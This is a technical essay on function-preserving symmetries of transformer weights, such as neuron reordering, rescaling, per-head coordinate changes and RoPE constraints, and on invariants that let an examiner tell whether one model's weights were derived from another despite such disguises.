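# Weight-space symmetries and invariant functions for comparing transformer parameters

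## Why comparing raw weights fails

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models. What a transformer computes depends on its architecture, which is often public and common to many models, and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Training from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from weights that someone else has published, usually under a licence with conditions such as attribution. Some leave the attribution out. For example, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost in the Transformer* that the makers of Llama3-V presented a repackaged version of another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, as their own.

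Settling such a case means deciding whether one set of weights was derived from the other. Measuring how closely the corresponding numbers agree works well when the models' makers have hidden nothing. It fails once somebody rewrites the weights, because there are an enormous number of ways to change most of a transformer's weights without changing any of its outputs.

### What a transformer computes

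Throughout, vectors are rows and weight matrices multiply them from the right. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of v entries. The embedding matrix E, of size v × d, has one row per vocabulary token, so a text of s tokens becomes an s × d matrix H. Each row of H is the residual stream at one position, a vector of width d that every layer takes as input and adds its output to. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has d = 4,096 and 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

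A normalisation precedes each layer. RMSNorm divides a row h by its root mean square and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned number, the norm gain. With the gains in a vector g,

RMSNorm(h) = (h / rms(h)) · diag(g), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d).

In practice, a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias.

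Attention moves information between positions. Let X be the normalised stream. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, all of size d × k, together with an output matrix W_O of size k × d. One head computes

softmax(X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √k) · X W_V W_O.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive coefficients that add up to one, which determine how much each position takes from itself and from earlier positions. The layer then adds up the results of its heads. The formula contains two d × d matrix products, the QK product W_Q W_Kᵀ and the VO product W_V W_O. Most current models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position, and grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head.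 Each restricts the ways the weights can be rewritten without changing the layer's output.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In its gated form it sends a normalised row x to

F(x) = (σ(x W_G) ⊙ x W₁) W₂.

Here W_G and W₁ have size d × m, W₂ has size m × d, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ applies one fixed scalar function to every coordinate. A neuron is one of the m hidden coordinates, together with its column of W_G, its column of W₁ and its row of W₂. Older models have no gate and compute σ(x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂, with bias vectors b₁ and b₂.

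Each block first replaces H with H + Attention(RMSNorm(H)), then replaces the new H with H + F(RMSNorm(H)). The two RMSNorms have separate gains. A final RMSNorm follows the last block, and an output matrix U of size d × v then maps each row to one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. Some models reuse the embedding matrix by setting U = Eᵀ. Below, θ denotes all the weights of a model, and f(θ, x) denotes its output on input x.

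The row convention comes from *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a method for identifying a language model's base model from its weights. Its equations use the ungated layer and omit the norms and residual additions. This shortens the algebra, but the omitted parts help determine which rewritings are available. For example, the residual additions require all layers to use the same coordinates for the stream, so nobody can reorder them in one layer alone.

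### The examiner and the suspect

The examiner has the full weights of models A and B and must decide whether B derives from A. The suspect is whoever produced B. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) defines B as related to A if B is identical to A or somebody made it by transforming A. A shared architecture alone does not count. The paper also assumes that the suspect has A, knows the examiner's method, and may fine-tune, prune, merge, quantise or permute the weights as long as the model keeps its main abilities.

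Permutation is the only one of these options that leaves the function exactly unchanged. It belongs to a larger family of rewritings that need no data or training. To show why that family deserves separate study, we first look at how well plain comparison works against a suspect who can only train.

### Parameter cosine similarity

Zeng and colleagues flatten every weight matrix and bias of a model into one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. This is parameter cosine similarity, or PCS:

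PCS(A, B) = ⟨θ_A, θ_B⟩ / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖).

*AttnDiff* (2026) explains that the calculation pairs the matrices of corresponding layers before flattening them. It therefore works only if the two models' corresponding matrices have the same shapes.

When models' weights have not been disguised, cosine similarity separates derived models from independently trained ones almost perfectly. Zeng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with ten models that other groups had built from it. On a scale where 100 means the same direction, all ten scored between 99.52 (Chinese-Alpaca) and 99.91 (Alpaca), which puts them within about six degrees of the base. They scored this high even though they had been further trained for various purposes, including following instructions, reading images and, through extensive further pretraining, handling Chinese. Four independently trained models of the same size scored 0.28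 (InternLM), 0.83 (Baichuan), 1.16 (OpenLLaMA) and 1.51 (LLaMA-2). The scores were low even for OpenLLaMA, a deliberate reproduction of LLaMA, and LLaMA-2, LLaMA's direct successor from the same company.

The weights of separately trained models are nearly orthogonal, mostly because of high-dimensional geometry. Two random vectors with n independent coordinates have a cosine of the order of 1/√n, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. Separate training runs start from different random weights, and nothing in training pulls them towards a common direction. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only slightly.

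Zeng and colleagues tested whether a suspect model could hide its origin by moving its weights further from the base model's. They repeated the fine-tuning that turns LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, but added the absolute value of the cosine between the current and base weights to the loss, so that training would also drive the weights away from the base direction. The ordinary Alpaca averages 62.54 over eight standard benchmarks. With the extra term, the average had already dropped to 40.25 when PCS was still 97.13, and it was 33.38 at a PCS of 87.21. Lowering PCS to 77.56 made no further difference, since little of the model's ability remained. On HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25, the score fell from 75.64 to 26.09.

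Zeng and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that a model can hardly keep its abilities without staying close to its base. Their experiment covers one base model and one rather crude way of pushing the weights away from it, and later measurements by Tang and colleagues include working models that have moved a long way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity to Llama-2-7B is 0.93 for a Chinese version with 13 billion tokens of further training, 0.53 for Code Llama with 500 billion, and 0.51 for the mathematics model Llemma with 700 billion. Moving that far took hundreds of billions of tokens, and the scores are still far above the 0.034 average for unrelated pairs in the same study. Further training is therefore a poor way to hide a model's origin, whereas the rewritings described next take almost no compute and do the model no harm.

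### Swapping two neurons

The smallest example fits on a few lines. Take an ungated feed-forward layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs, and no biases. Let W₁ have the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let W₂ have the rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1). On the input x = (x₁, x₂) the layer computes

F(x) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂) · (2, 0) + σ(3x₁ − x₂) · (−1, 1).

Each neuron contributes one term to F(x). Swapping the neurons exchanges both the two columns of W₁ and the two rows of W₂. This reverses the order of the terms but doesn't change their sum, so F(x) stays the same for every x and every choice of σ. For example, with the ReLU function σ(z) = max(z, 0), the input (1, 1) gives 3 · (2, 0) + 2 · (−1, 1) = (4, 2) before the swap and 2 · (−1, 1) + 3 · (2, 0) = (4, 2) after it.

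The flattened weights are another matter. Their squared length is 15 from W₁ plus 6 from W₂, or 21, and the swap does not change it. For the inner product of the old vector with the new one, each column of W₁ meets the other column, which gives 3 − 2 = 1 twice, and each row of W₂ meets the other row, which gives −2 twice. The total is 2 − 4 = −2, so

cosine = −2/21 ≈ −0.095.

Two layers that compute the same function score slightly below zero, about where two unrelated layers would land.

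In a large model, the inner product after a permutation pairs each neuron with a different one. Different neurons in a wide layer are roughly orthogonal, so the permuted weights contribute almost nothing, and PCS falls to approximately the unpermuted weights' share of the squared length. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 64 percent of the parameters, so shuffling the neurons of every feed-forward layer should lower PCS to about 0.36 if weights are of similar size throughout the model.

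### Scores of rewritten models

Wang and colleagues, whose GhostSpec method compares the spectra of weight products, ran this test on the real Llama-2-7B. It scored 0.39 against its permuted copy, close to the estimate. For a second copy, they left the neurons in place and applied rotations and rescalings to the attention matrices, chosen so that the effects cancel. That copy scored 0.60. Llemma, which had hundreds of billions of tokens of extra training, scored 0.51 in the same comparison, higher than the permuted copy, even though the permuted copy computes the same function as Llama-2-7B.

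These two rewrites only partly disguise a copy, and a low enough PCS threshold still detects it. Across 55 model pairs, Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.12 best separated related from unrelated pairs, and both copies score well above it. Tang and colleagues also permuted the coordinates of the residual stream, which changes nearly every matrix in the model. The table gives the PCS of each rewritten copy with its original.

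| What the rewriting permutes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Coordinates inside attention | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Permuting the residual stream alone lowers the score for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.043, so close to the 0.034 average for unrelated pairs that no threshold can reliably separate the two. The same permutation lowers the score for Qwen2.5-7B less, probably because its query, key and value projections have bias vectors. These vectors are in the coordinates of the heads, so permuting the stream doesn't reorder them, and a few large entries can dominate the cosine similarity. Combining all three permutations brings the score for Qwen2.5-7B below 0.12 as well.

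In exact arithmetic the outputs do not change, and on a real machine they change only through rounding. *SELF* (2025) reports a test in which reordering the hidden dimensions throughout a model, including the norm parameters, changed the logits by only 8.21 × 10⁻⁵, a difference that no benchmark or conversation would reveal.

### Symmetries, orbits and invariants

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, list uniform scaling, permutation of hidden units and changes of coordinates between consecutive linear maps among the transformations that make naive weight comparison unreliable. All of these are instances of one notion, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define precisely. A function-preserving transformation, or symmetry, is a change g of the weights such that

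f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x.

A change to the weights is a symmetry only if it preserves the model's output on every input. Preserving only the average loss, or only the outputs on some test set, is not enough. Applying two symmetries in succession gives a symmetry, and so does undoing one. A collection of symmetries closed under both operations is a group.

The orbit of θ under a group is the set of all weight settings that the group's transformations can produce from θ. The orbit of the two-neuron layer under neuron swaps has two members. A feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits. The orbit is infinite when the group includes continuous changes, such as rotations. A suspect who holds A can publish any point of its orbit, so the examiner must determine whether B lies on the orbit of A or,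 if B has been trained further, close to it.

An invariant is a function I of the weights that is constant on every orbit, meaning I(g·θ) = I(θ) for every g in the group. For the two-neuron layer under swaps, the squared length, 21, is an invariant. The squared length of the first column of W₁ is not, since a swap changes it from 5 to 10. A complete invariant also takes different values on different orbits, so I(θ) = I(θ′) implies that some g in the group carries θ to θ′. In this small case, the unordered collection of neurons, each recorded as its incoming weights together with its outgoing weights, is a complete invariant, because two layers have the same collection exactly when one is a reordering of the other.

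An invariant is complete only relative to a group of symmetries, and that group may not include every change to the weights that preserves the function. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that computes max(ax + b, 0) from a number x. Its output is zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), yet no permutation or positive rescaling turns one pair into the other. For networks with the activation function tanh, mathematicians have proved that permutations and sign flips account for all the redundancy under certain conditions, but ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. An invariant that is complete for a known group therefore determines whether two models are equivalent under that group, but models that are not equivalent under it may still compute the same function.

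One way an invariant can fail is by changing under a symmetry that the examiner left out of the group, so that a disguised copy passes for an independent model. The collection of neurons just described can fail this way. If σ is ReLU, a suspect can double the incoming weights (1, 2) to (2, 4) and halve the outgoing weights (2, 0) to (1, 0), which changes the collection without changing the function. PCS is the extreme case because it changes under almost every symmetry.

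The opposite failure is to give unrelated models the same value, so that the examiner accuses an innocent developer. The squared length can fail this way too. A layer whose W₁ has columns (4, 1) and (0, 1) and whose W₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) also has a squared length of 21 but computes a different function. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they tested REEF, which compares the hidden states of two models on the same inputs with a measure that permutations cannot affect. REEF gave the permuted copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scores above 0.999, but it also gave 672 unrelated pairs an average of 0.728, and at a threshold of 0.5 it classified none of them as unrelated.

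Someone who disguises a model may also fine-tune it, and then no invariant will match exactly. The examiner needs invariants that change only slightly when the weights do, and a way to judge how close a match must be. HuRef's invariant terms, products in which the matrices used to disguise the model cancel, are one attempt at this.

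## Reordering and rescaling feed-forward neurons

The swap of two neurons in the example above is the smallest case of a symmetry that every feed-forward layer has. Let P be a permutation matrix of size m × m, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by P from the right reorders columns, and PPᵀ = I. In the ungated layer, replace

W₁ → W₁P, b₁ → b₁P, W₂ → PᵀW₂.

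Two lines prove that the output stays the same:

σ(xW₁P + b₁P) = σ(xW₁ + b₁)P, because σ applies the same function to every coordinate;

σ(xW₁ + b₁)P · PᵀW₂ + b₂ = σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, because PPᵀ = I.

The proof uses nothing else about σ, so it holds for any activation function. Zhao and colleagues credit the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. In a gated layer, the gate matrix W_G must also change to W_G P, because the entrywise product pairs each column of W_G with the corresponding column of W₁. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states that in all the common gated layers, the gate and value columns must move together with the rows of W₂.

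The 11,008! possible orders mentioned earlier for Llama-2-7B are for a single layer. P cancels before the layer adds anything to the residual stream, so the other layers are unaffected and each can have its own permutation. Over 32 layers, the number of equivalent models has about 1.27 million digits.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, used this freedom to identify who leaked a copy of a model. They gave each recipient a copy with its own arrangement of neurons and attention heads, chosen from a stored list. Reordering took 3.5 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion. The watermark was still fully readable after they either fine-tuned one such copy or set half of the weights to zero. They concede that a recipient who knows the method can easily shuffle the neurons again without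 harming the model. The owner could then still show that the model is a copy, but not who leaked it.

### What passes through an activation function

A suspect could try a more general invertible matrix A in place of P. This works if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every row z, because B⁻¹ can then go into W₂. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that A must then be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix. Their theorem covers every activation function whose graph is not a straight line and which has a derivative at all but finitely many points. The proof differentiates coordinate j of both sides with respect to z_i:

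σ′((zA)_j) · a_ij = σ′(z_i) · b_ij.

Suppose column j of A had two non-zero entries, a_ij and a_kj. Since σ′ is not constant, changing z_k alone would change the left side, but the right side does not contain z_k. Each column of A therefore has only one non-zero entry, and because A is invertible, these entries lie in different rows.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. The later layers can undo only the permutation and rescaling.

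What remains is a question about single neurons. For which numbers a and b does

σ(az) = bσ(z)

hold for every number z? Whenever it does, a suspect can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a and divide its output weights by b.

For ReLU, any positive a works with b = a, because max(az, 0) = a · max(z, 0). No negative a works for any b, because setting z = −1 would give −a = 0.

GELU, the activation function of GPT-2 and BERT, is σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For z ≠ 0, the equation σ(az) = bσ(z) becomes aΦ(az) = bΦ(z). As z approaches 0, both values of Φ approach 1/2, so b = a and hence Φ(az) = Φ(z). Since Φ is strictly increasing, a = 1, which rules out sign flips and all other rescaling. For example, GELU(2) is 1.954, but twice GELU(1) is 1.683. The same proof applies to SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has the logistic function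 in place of Φ. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows only permutations when aligning the feed-forward layers of GELU models, with a separate matrix for each layer.

These proofs concern changes that preserve the network's function whatever its weights are. A particular model may allow more changes if it has inactive neurons, like the one described earlier whose output is always zero, or duplicate neurons, which *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) also describes. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that for most architectures nobody has proved that the known symmetries are the only ones.

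### Gated layers

SwiGLU is the gated layer with SiLU as σ, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use it. Its three matrices are called the gate projection (W_G), the up-projection (W₁) and the down-projection (W₂). A neuron with gate column g, up column u and down row w contributes

σ(xg) · (xu) · w

to the output. Suppose somebody multiplies g by a, u by c and w by e. The contribution stays the same for every x and every choice of weights only if σ(az) · ce = σ(z) for all z. This is the equation from before with b = 1/(ce), and for SiLU it forces a = 1 and therefore ce = 1. The gate column must stay as it is. The factor c can be any number except zero, even a negative one, because xu does not pass through an activation function.

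With D for any invertible diagonal matrix, the full rewriting is

W_G → W_G P, W₁ → W₁PD, W₂ → D⁻¹PᵀW₂.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, states the rescaling for positive factors, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general form. SwiGLU and ReLU layers both have one free factor per neuron, but *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that the factors act on a different pair of matrices in each.

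For a numerical example, take the two neurons of the earlier example, with up columns (1, 2) and (3, −1) and down rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and add the gate columns (1, 0) and (0, 2). On the input (1, 1) the gates receive 1 and 2, which SiLU turns into 0.731 and 1.762, and the up values are 3 and 2. The output is

0.731 · 3 · (2, 0) + 1.762 · 2 · (−1, 1) = (0.863, 3.523).

Suppose we now multiply the first neuron's up column by −2, which gives (−2, −4), and divide its down row by −2, which gives (−1, 0). Its up value becomes −6, and its contribution is still 0.731 · (−6) · (−1, 0) = (4.386, 0). If we had multiplied the gate column by −2 instead of the up column, SiLU would have returned −0.238, and the contribution would have been (0.715, 0).

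Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers the case where every entry of D is 1 or −1, and proves that a gated layer allows any signed permutation of its hidden neurons, meaning any reordering combined with any choice of sign for each neuron's up and down weights. For 11,008 neurons, the signs multiply the number of equivalent layers by 2¹¹⁰⁰⁸. These are the only rewritings of this kind that preserve the length of every weight vector, so an examiner could not detect them from a list of column lengths. To match neurons by their up columns, the examiner must compare absolute values of the cosine, because a flipped neuron has a cosine of −1 with its original.

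Both kinds of factor can substantially lower parameter cosine similarity (PCS). The up- and down-projections hold about 43 percent of the parameters of Llama-2-7B. Flipping the signs of half the neurons in each layer makes these projections' contributions to the inner product roughly cancel, which should reduce PCS to about 0.57 without reordering any neurons. Large factors can lower PCS much further. If all weights are of similar size, multiplying the 4,096 up weights of one neuron by 2²⁰, about a million, and dividing its down weights by the same number lowers the model's PCS to about 0.002, because that column of up weights then accounts for almost the whole length of the weight vector. Scaling by powers of two causes no rounding error as long as every number stays within the range of the format, so the outputs would agree to the last bit. An examiner would spot such a column immediately,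 so a careful suspect would spread moderate factors over all the neurons.

Rescaled weights do not prove bad intent, since an honest developer's model may also differ from its base by scaling factors. Kim points out that routine compression makes similar changes: some quantisation methods even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers, and others shift scale from the activations into the weights.

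### Reordering experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. With K experts, the router is a matrix R of size d × K, and xR gives one score per expert. The layer typically keeps the k highest scores, applies a softmax to them and adds up the selected experts' outputs with the resulting coefficients. Reordering the experts and the columns of R in the same way only changes the order of the terms in this sum. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) therefore counts K! equivalent copies. For eight experts, this is 40,320, which is small compared with the number of possible neuron orderings. A suspect can still permute and rescale the neurons within each expert separately.

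Adding the same vector to every column of R also leaves the routing unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a token by the same amount, which affects neither their ranking nor the softmax. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that reordering and common shifts are the only symmetries of the routing when the softmax runs over all experts. They assume that no two experts compute the same function and that the differences between router columns are all distinct. Their theorem for top-k routing, with k of at least 2, needs stronger assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. The experts of two equivalent models must agree on the inputs for which the router selects them, but may differ on other inputs.

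To compare two such layers, an examiner can subtract the mean column from each column of R, which removes the shift, and then treat the experts as an unordered collection, each with its router column attached.

### Which products stay the same

Write u_j, g_j and w_j for the up column, gate column and down row of neuron j. Then

W₁W₂ = Σ_j u_j w_j and W_G W₂ = Σ_j g_j w_j,

where each term is a d × d matrix. Reordering the neurons reorders the terms, so both sums are invariant under permutation. Rescaling replaces u_j w_j with (c u_j)(w_j/c), which is the same matrix, but it replaces g_j w_j with g_j w_j/c. The up-times-down product, on which HuRef's feed-forward term rests, is therefore an invariant of a SwiGLU layer under every change in this section, and the gate-times-down product is not. In the numerical example, W₁W₂ has the rows (−1, 3) and (5, −1) both before and after the rescaling.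 W_G W₂ starts with the rows (2, 0) and (−2, 2), and the rescaling turns its first row into (−1, 0).

Whether W₁W₂ is invariant depends on the activation function. The table applies the one-neuron equation to six kinds of layer. GeGLU and ReGLU are gated layers with GELU and ReLU as σ.

| Layer | Factors that leave a neuron's contribution unchanged | Is W₁W₂ invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU, ungated | only 1 | yes |
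| tanh, ungated | −1 on input and output weights | yes |
| ReLU, ungated | a > 0 on input weights, 1/a on output weights | yes |
| Squared ReLU, ungated | a > 0 on input weights, 1/a² on output weights | no |
| SwiGLU or GeGLU | c ≠ 0 on up weights, 1/c on down weights | yes |
| ReGLU | a > 0 on gate weights, c ≠ 0 on up weights, 1/(ac) on down weights | no |

Even where W₁W₂ is invariant, it is far from complete. It omits the gate, and replacing W₁ with W₁M and W₂ with M⁻¹W₂ leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix M, although most such changes ruin the layer. For SwiGLU, W_G W_Gᵀ supplies some of the missing information and is also unaffected by permutation and by rescaling of the up- and down-projections. The unordered collection of pairs (g_j, u_j w_j) is complete for these changes if no neuron has an up column or down row consisting only of zeros, because u_j w_j then determines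 u_j and w_j up to the factor c. The same construction would fail for an ungated ReLU layer, because a neuron with weights u and w has the same product as one with −u and −w, yet the two neurons respond to opposite inputs.

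## Reordering heads and changing coordinates inside them

In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which rules out almost any change of coordinates beyond reordering and rescaling. In attention, the softmax acts on scores, one for each pair of positions, and each score is already a sum over the head's k coordinates. The head's output is S X W_V W_O, where S is its matrix of softmax coefficients. There is no nonlinear function between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O, so a suspect can insert any invertible matrix there together with its inverse without changing the head's output. RoPE removes most of this freedom for queries and keys, but none of it for values.

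### Reordering whole heads

A layer sums the outputs of its h heads, so the heads can be in any order. Model files usually store the query matrices of all heads side by side as one large d × hk matrix, do the same for the keys and the values, and stack the output matrices into one of size hk × d. To exchange two heads, a suspect swaps two blocks of k columns in the query, key and value matrices and the corresponding blocks of k rows in the output matrix. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) points out that the blocks in all four matrices must move together. If only the queries and keys moved, each of the two heads would apply its attention pattern to the other's values.

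The heads in a 32-head layer can be ordered in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways, and every layer can have a different order. Matching 32 heads to 32 others is computationally easy once the examiner knows what to compare. Comparing raw weights is not enough, because a suspect can also change the coordinates inside each head, which changes the weights without changing the layer's output.

### Changing coordinates inside a head

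Let C be any invertible k × k matrix, let C⁻ᵀ be the transpose of its inverse, and replace

W_Q → W_Q C, W_K → W_K C⁻ᵀ.

The scores depend on these two matrices only through the QK product, which stays the same:

W_Q C (W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The values allow the same kind of change. With another invertible k × k matrix N, replace

W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹ W_O.

The coefficients in S multiply the values from the left and mix positions, while N multiplies them from the right and mixes coordinates. The two do not interfere, and N cancels:

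S X W_V N · N⁻¹ W_O = S X W_V W_O.

Each head can have its own C and N, chosen independently of each other. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* gives both rules in this form. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) notes that the choice is also free in every layer, because nothing outside the layer uses these coordinates.

The simplest choice is C = N = −I, which only requires the suspect to flip the sign of every attention weight. Attention holds about 32 percent of the parameters of Llama-2-7B. If all weights are of similar size, the flip changes attention's contribution to PCS from 0.32 to −0.32, and the score falls from 1 to about 0.36.

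Activations inside a head are no safer to compare than weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that when C can be any invertible matrix, no inner product on the query vectors keeps its value under every C. The lengths of queries and the angles between them therefore depend on the particular weights, and can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. C has no effect on the residual stream, so angles measured there do not have this problem.

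Honest developers also change these coordinates, so rotated value coordinates, like rescaled neurons, do not prove bad intent. One reason is quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid. A few very large activations force the grid to be coarser for all the others. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) learns rotations that spread these outliers over many coordinates, and merges the rotation of the values into W_V and W_O. Before quantisation, Llama-2-7B with the same fine-tuning had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08 both with and without the learned rotations.

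### Why coordinates cannot move between heads

C and N act on one head at a time. Could a suspect multiply the large d × hk matrices by an invertible matrix that mixes the coordinates of different heads?

Exchanging even one coordinate between two heads can change the function the layer computes. Take two heads of width 2 and exchange their second coordinates in all four matrices (query, key, value and output). Each head's attention score is a sum of contributions, one per coordinate. Suppose that, at one position, the coordinates contribute 3 and 1 to the score of token a minus the score of token b in head 1, and −3 and −1 in head 2. The difference in head 1 is then 4, and if there are no other tokens, its softmax gives token a the coefficient 0.982. After the exchange, the difference in head 1 is 3 − 1 = 2, and the coefficient drops to 0.881. The sum of the differences over both heads is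 zero before and after, but each head applies the softmax only to its own scores.

Mixing the values fails for a similar reason. Head 1 would average some of head 2's values using its own coefficients S₁ instead of S₂. Multiplying the output matrices by N⁻¹ cannot undo this in general, because S₁ and S₂ differ and vary with the input.

Kozyra and Bronstein found that a published method, which represents a network's weights as a graph, wrongly treated exchanges of coordinates between heads as harmless because the graph did not record which head each coordinate belonged to. The method also excluded some harmless changes because it tied the order of the value coordinates to the order of the query and key coordinates.

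### What RoPE does to queries and keys

Older models encode word order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, observe that adding fixed position vectors does not change the symmetries of attention, because it only shifts the layer's input. RoPE acts inside the head, between C and the inverse that has to cancel it.

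RoPE divides the k coordinates of a query or key into k/2 pairs. At position m it rotates pair j by the angle mφ_j, where φ_j = 10,000^(−2(j−1)/k) in the original version. For a head of width 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 0.0001. Let R_m be the k × k matrix that performs all these rotations. The score of position m for position n, before division by √k, is

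x_m W_Q R_m (x_n W_K R_n)ᵀ = x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

because rotating forward by n steps and back again cancels. After the change of coordinates, the matrix in the middle is C R_t C⁻¹, with t = m − n. The scores stay the same for all inputs only if C R_t C⁻¹ = R_t, or

C R_t = R_t C for every distance t.

C must commute with every positional rotation. Faroz (2026), in *MeRoTune*, works out which matrices do. For a single pair, let T be the rotation by an angle θ, with the rows (c, u) and (−u, c), where c = cos θ and u = sin θ. Let M be any 2 × 2 matrix, with the rows (p, q) and (r, s). Multiplying out gives

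MT: rows (pc − qu, pu + qc) and (rc − su, ru + sc);

TM: rows (pc + ru, qc + su) and (rc − pu, sc − qu).

The top left entries are equal only if −qu = ru, and the top right entries only if pu = su. The bottom row gives the same two conditions. If θ is not a multiple of a half turn, u is not zero, so r = −q and s = p. M therefore has the rows (p, q) and (−q, p), so it is a rotation scaled by √(p² + q²). Conversely, every such matrix commutes with T, since rotations of a plane commute.

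It remains to show that C cannot mix different pairs. Treat each pair as a complex number z, so that a rotation by α is multiplication by e^{iα}. Every linear map from one pair to another then has the form z → az + bz̄, where a and b are complex numbers and z̄ is the conjugate of z. If one pair turns by β per position and the other by α, the map commutes with the rotations only if

a e^{iβ} = a e^{iα} and b e^{−iβ} = b e^{iα}.

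The pairs turn at different speeds, all greater than zero and at most one radian per position, so each equation holds only if a = b = 0. C therefore consists of k/2 separate blocks, each with one angle and one scale factor. For a head of width 128, C has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

For example, if one coordinate pair has the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1), their score is 5 at distance zero and −5 at a distance where RoPE rotates the query by a quarter turn relative to the key, to (−2, 1). Doubling the first coordinate of the query and halving that of the key gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1). The score at distance zero is still 5, but after the quarter turn it is −1. If the original query, as a row vector, is instead multiplied by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which is a scaled rotation, and the original key by its inverse transpose, they become (−1, 3) and (1, 2), and the scores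 stay 5 and −5.

The scaling paper, which aligns models to average their weights, allows any invertible C and only mentions that RoPE can restrict the choice. Faroz objects that an unrestricted matrix does not cancel in a RoPE model and distorts how attention depends on distance. An examiner could make a similar error by treating two RoPE heads as equivalent because their QK products agree. In the example above, doubling one coordinate leaves the QK product unchanged but changes the function.

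Some models keep more of the original freedom because they rotate only some of each head's coordinates. The Pythia models rotate a quarter of them, so any invertible matrix can mix the rest with each other. A Pythia head of width 128 has 32 rotated coordinates and 96 unrotated ones, so its allowed coordinate changes have 32 + 96² = 9,248 free parameters.

RoPE does not act on the values, so N can still be any invertible matrix. Within attention, Bento and Seabra rotate only the values, because RoPE allows the queries and keys just one rotation angle per pair of coordinates, which is too restrictive to suppress outliers.

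RoPE rules out reordering the query and key coordinates inside a head, because the only permutation matrix made of blocks with the rows (p, q) and (−q, p) is the identity. It still allows each pair of coordinates to be rotated by its own angle, which is enough to disguise a copied model. For example, rotating every pair by 90 degrees replaces the columns a and b of W_Q with −b and a. The inner product of the old columns with the new ones is −a·b + b·a = 0, and the same happens in W_K. Both matrices are then orthogonal to their originals, although their entries have changed only in position and sign.

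### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, a suspect who multiplies a shared key matrix by C⁻ᵀ must use the same C for every query head in the group. Each head still has its own output matrix, but all the output matrices in a group must undo the same N applied to the shared value matrix. The suspect can reorder heads within a group and can reorder whole groups. With 32 query heads in 8 groups of four, this allows 8! · (4!)⁸, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, of the 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

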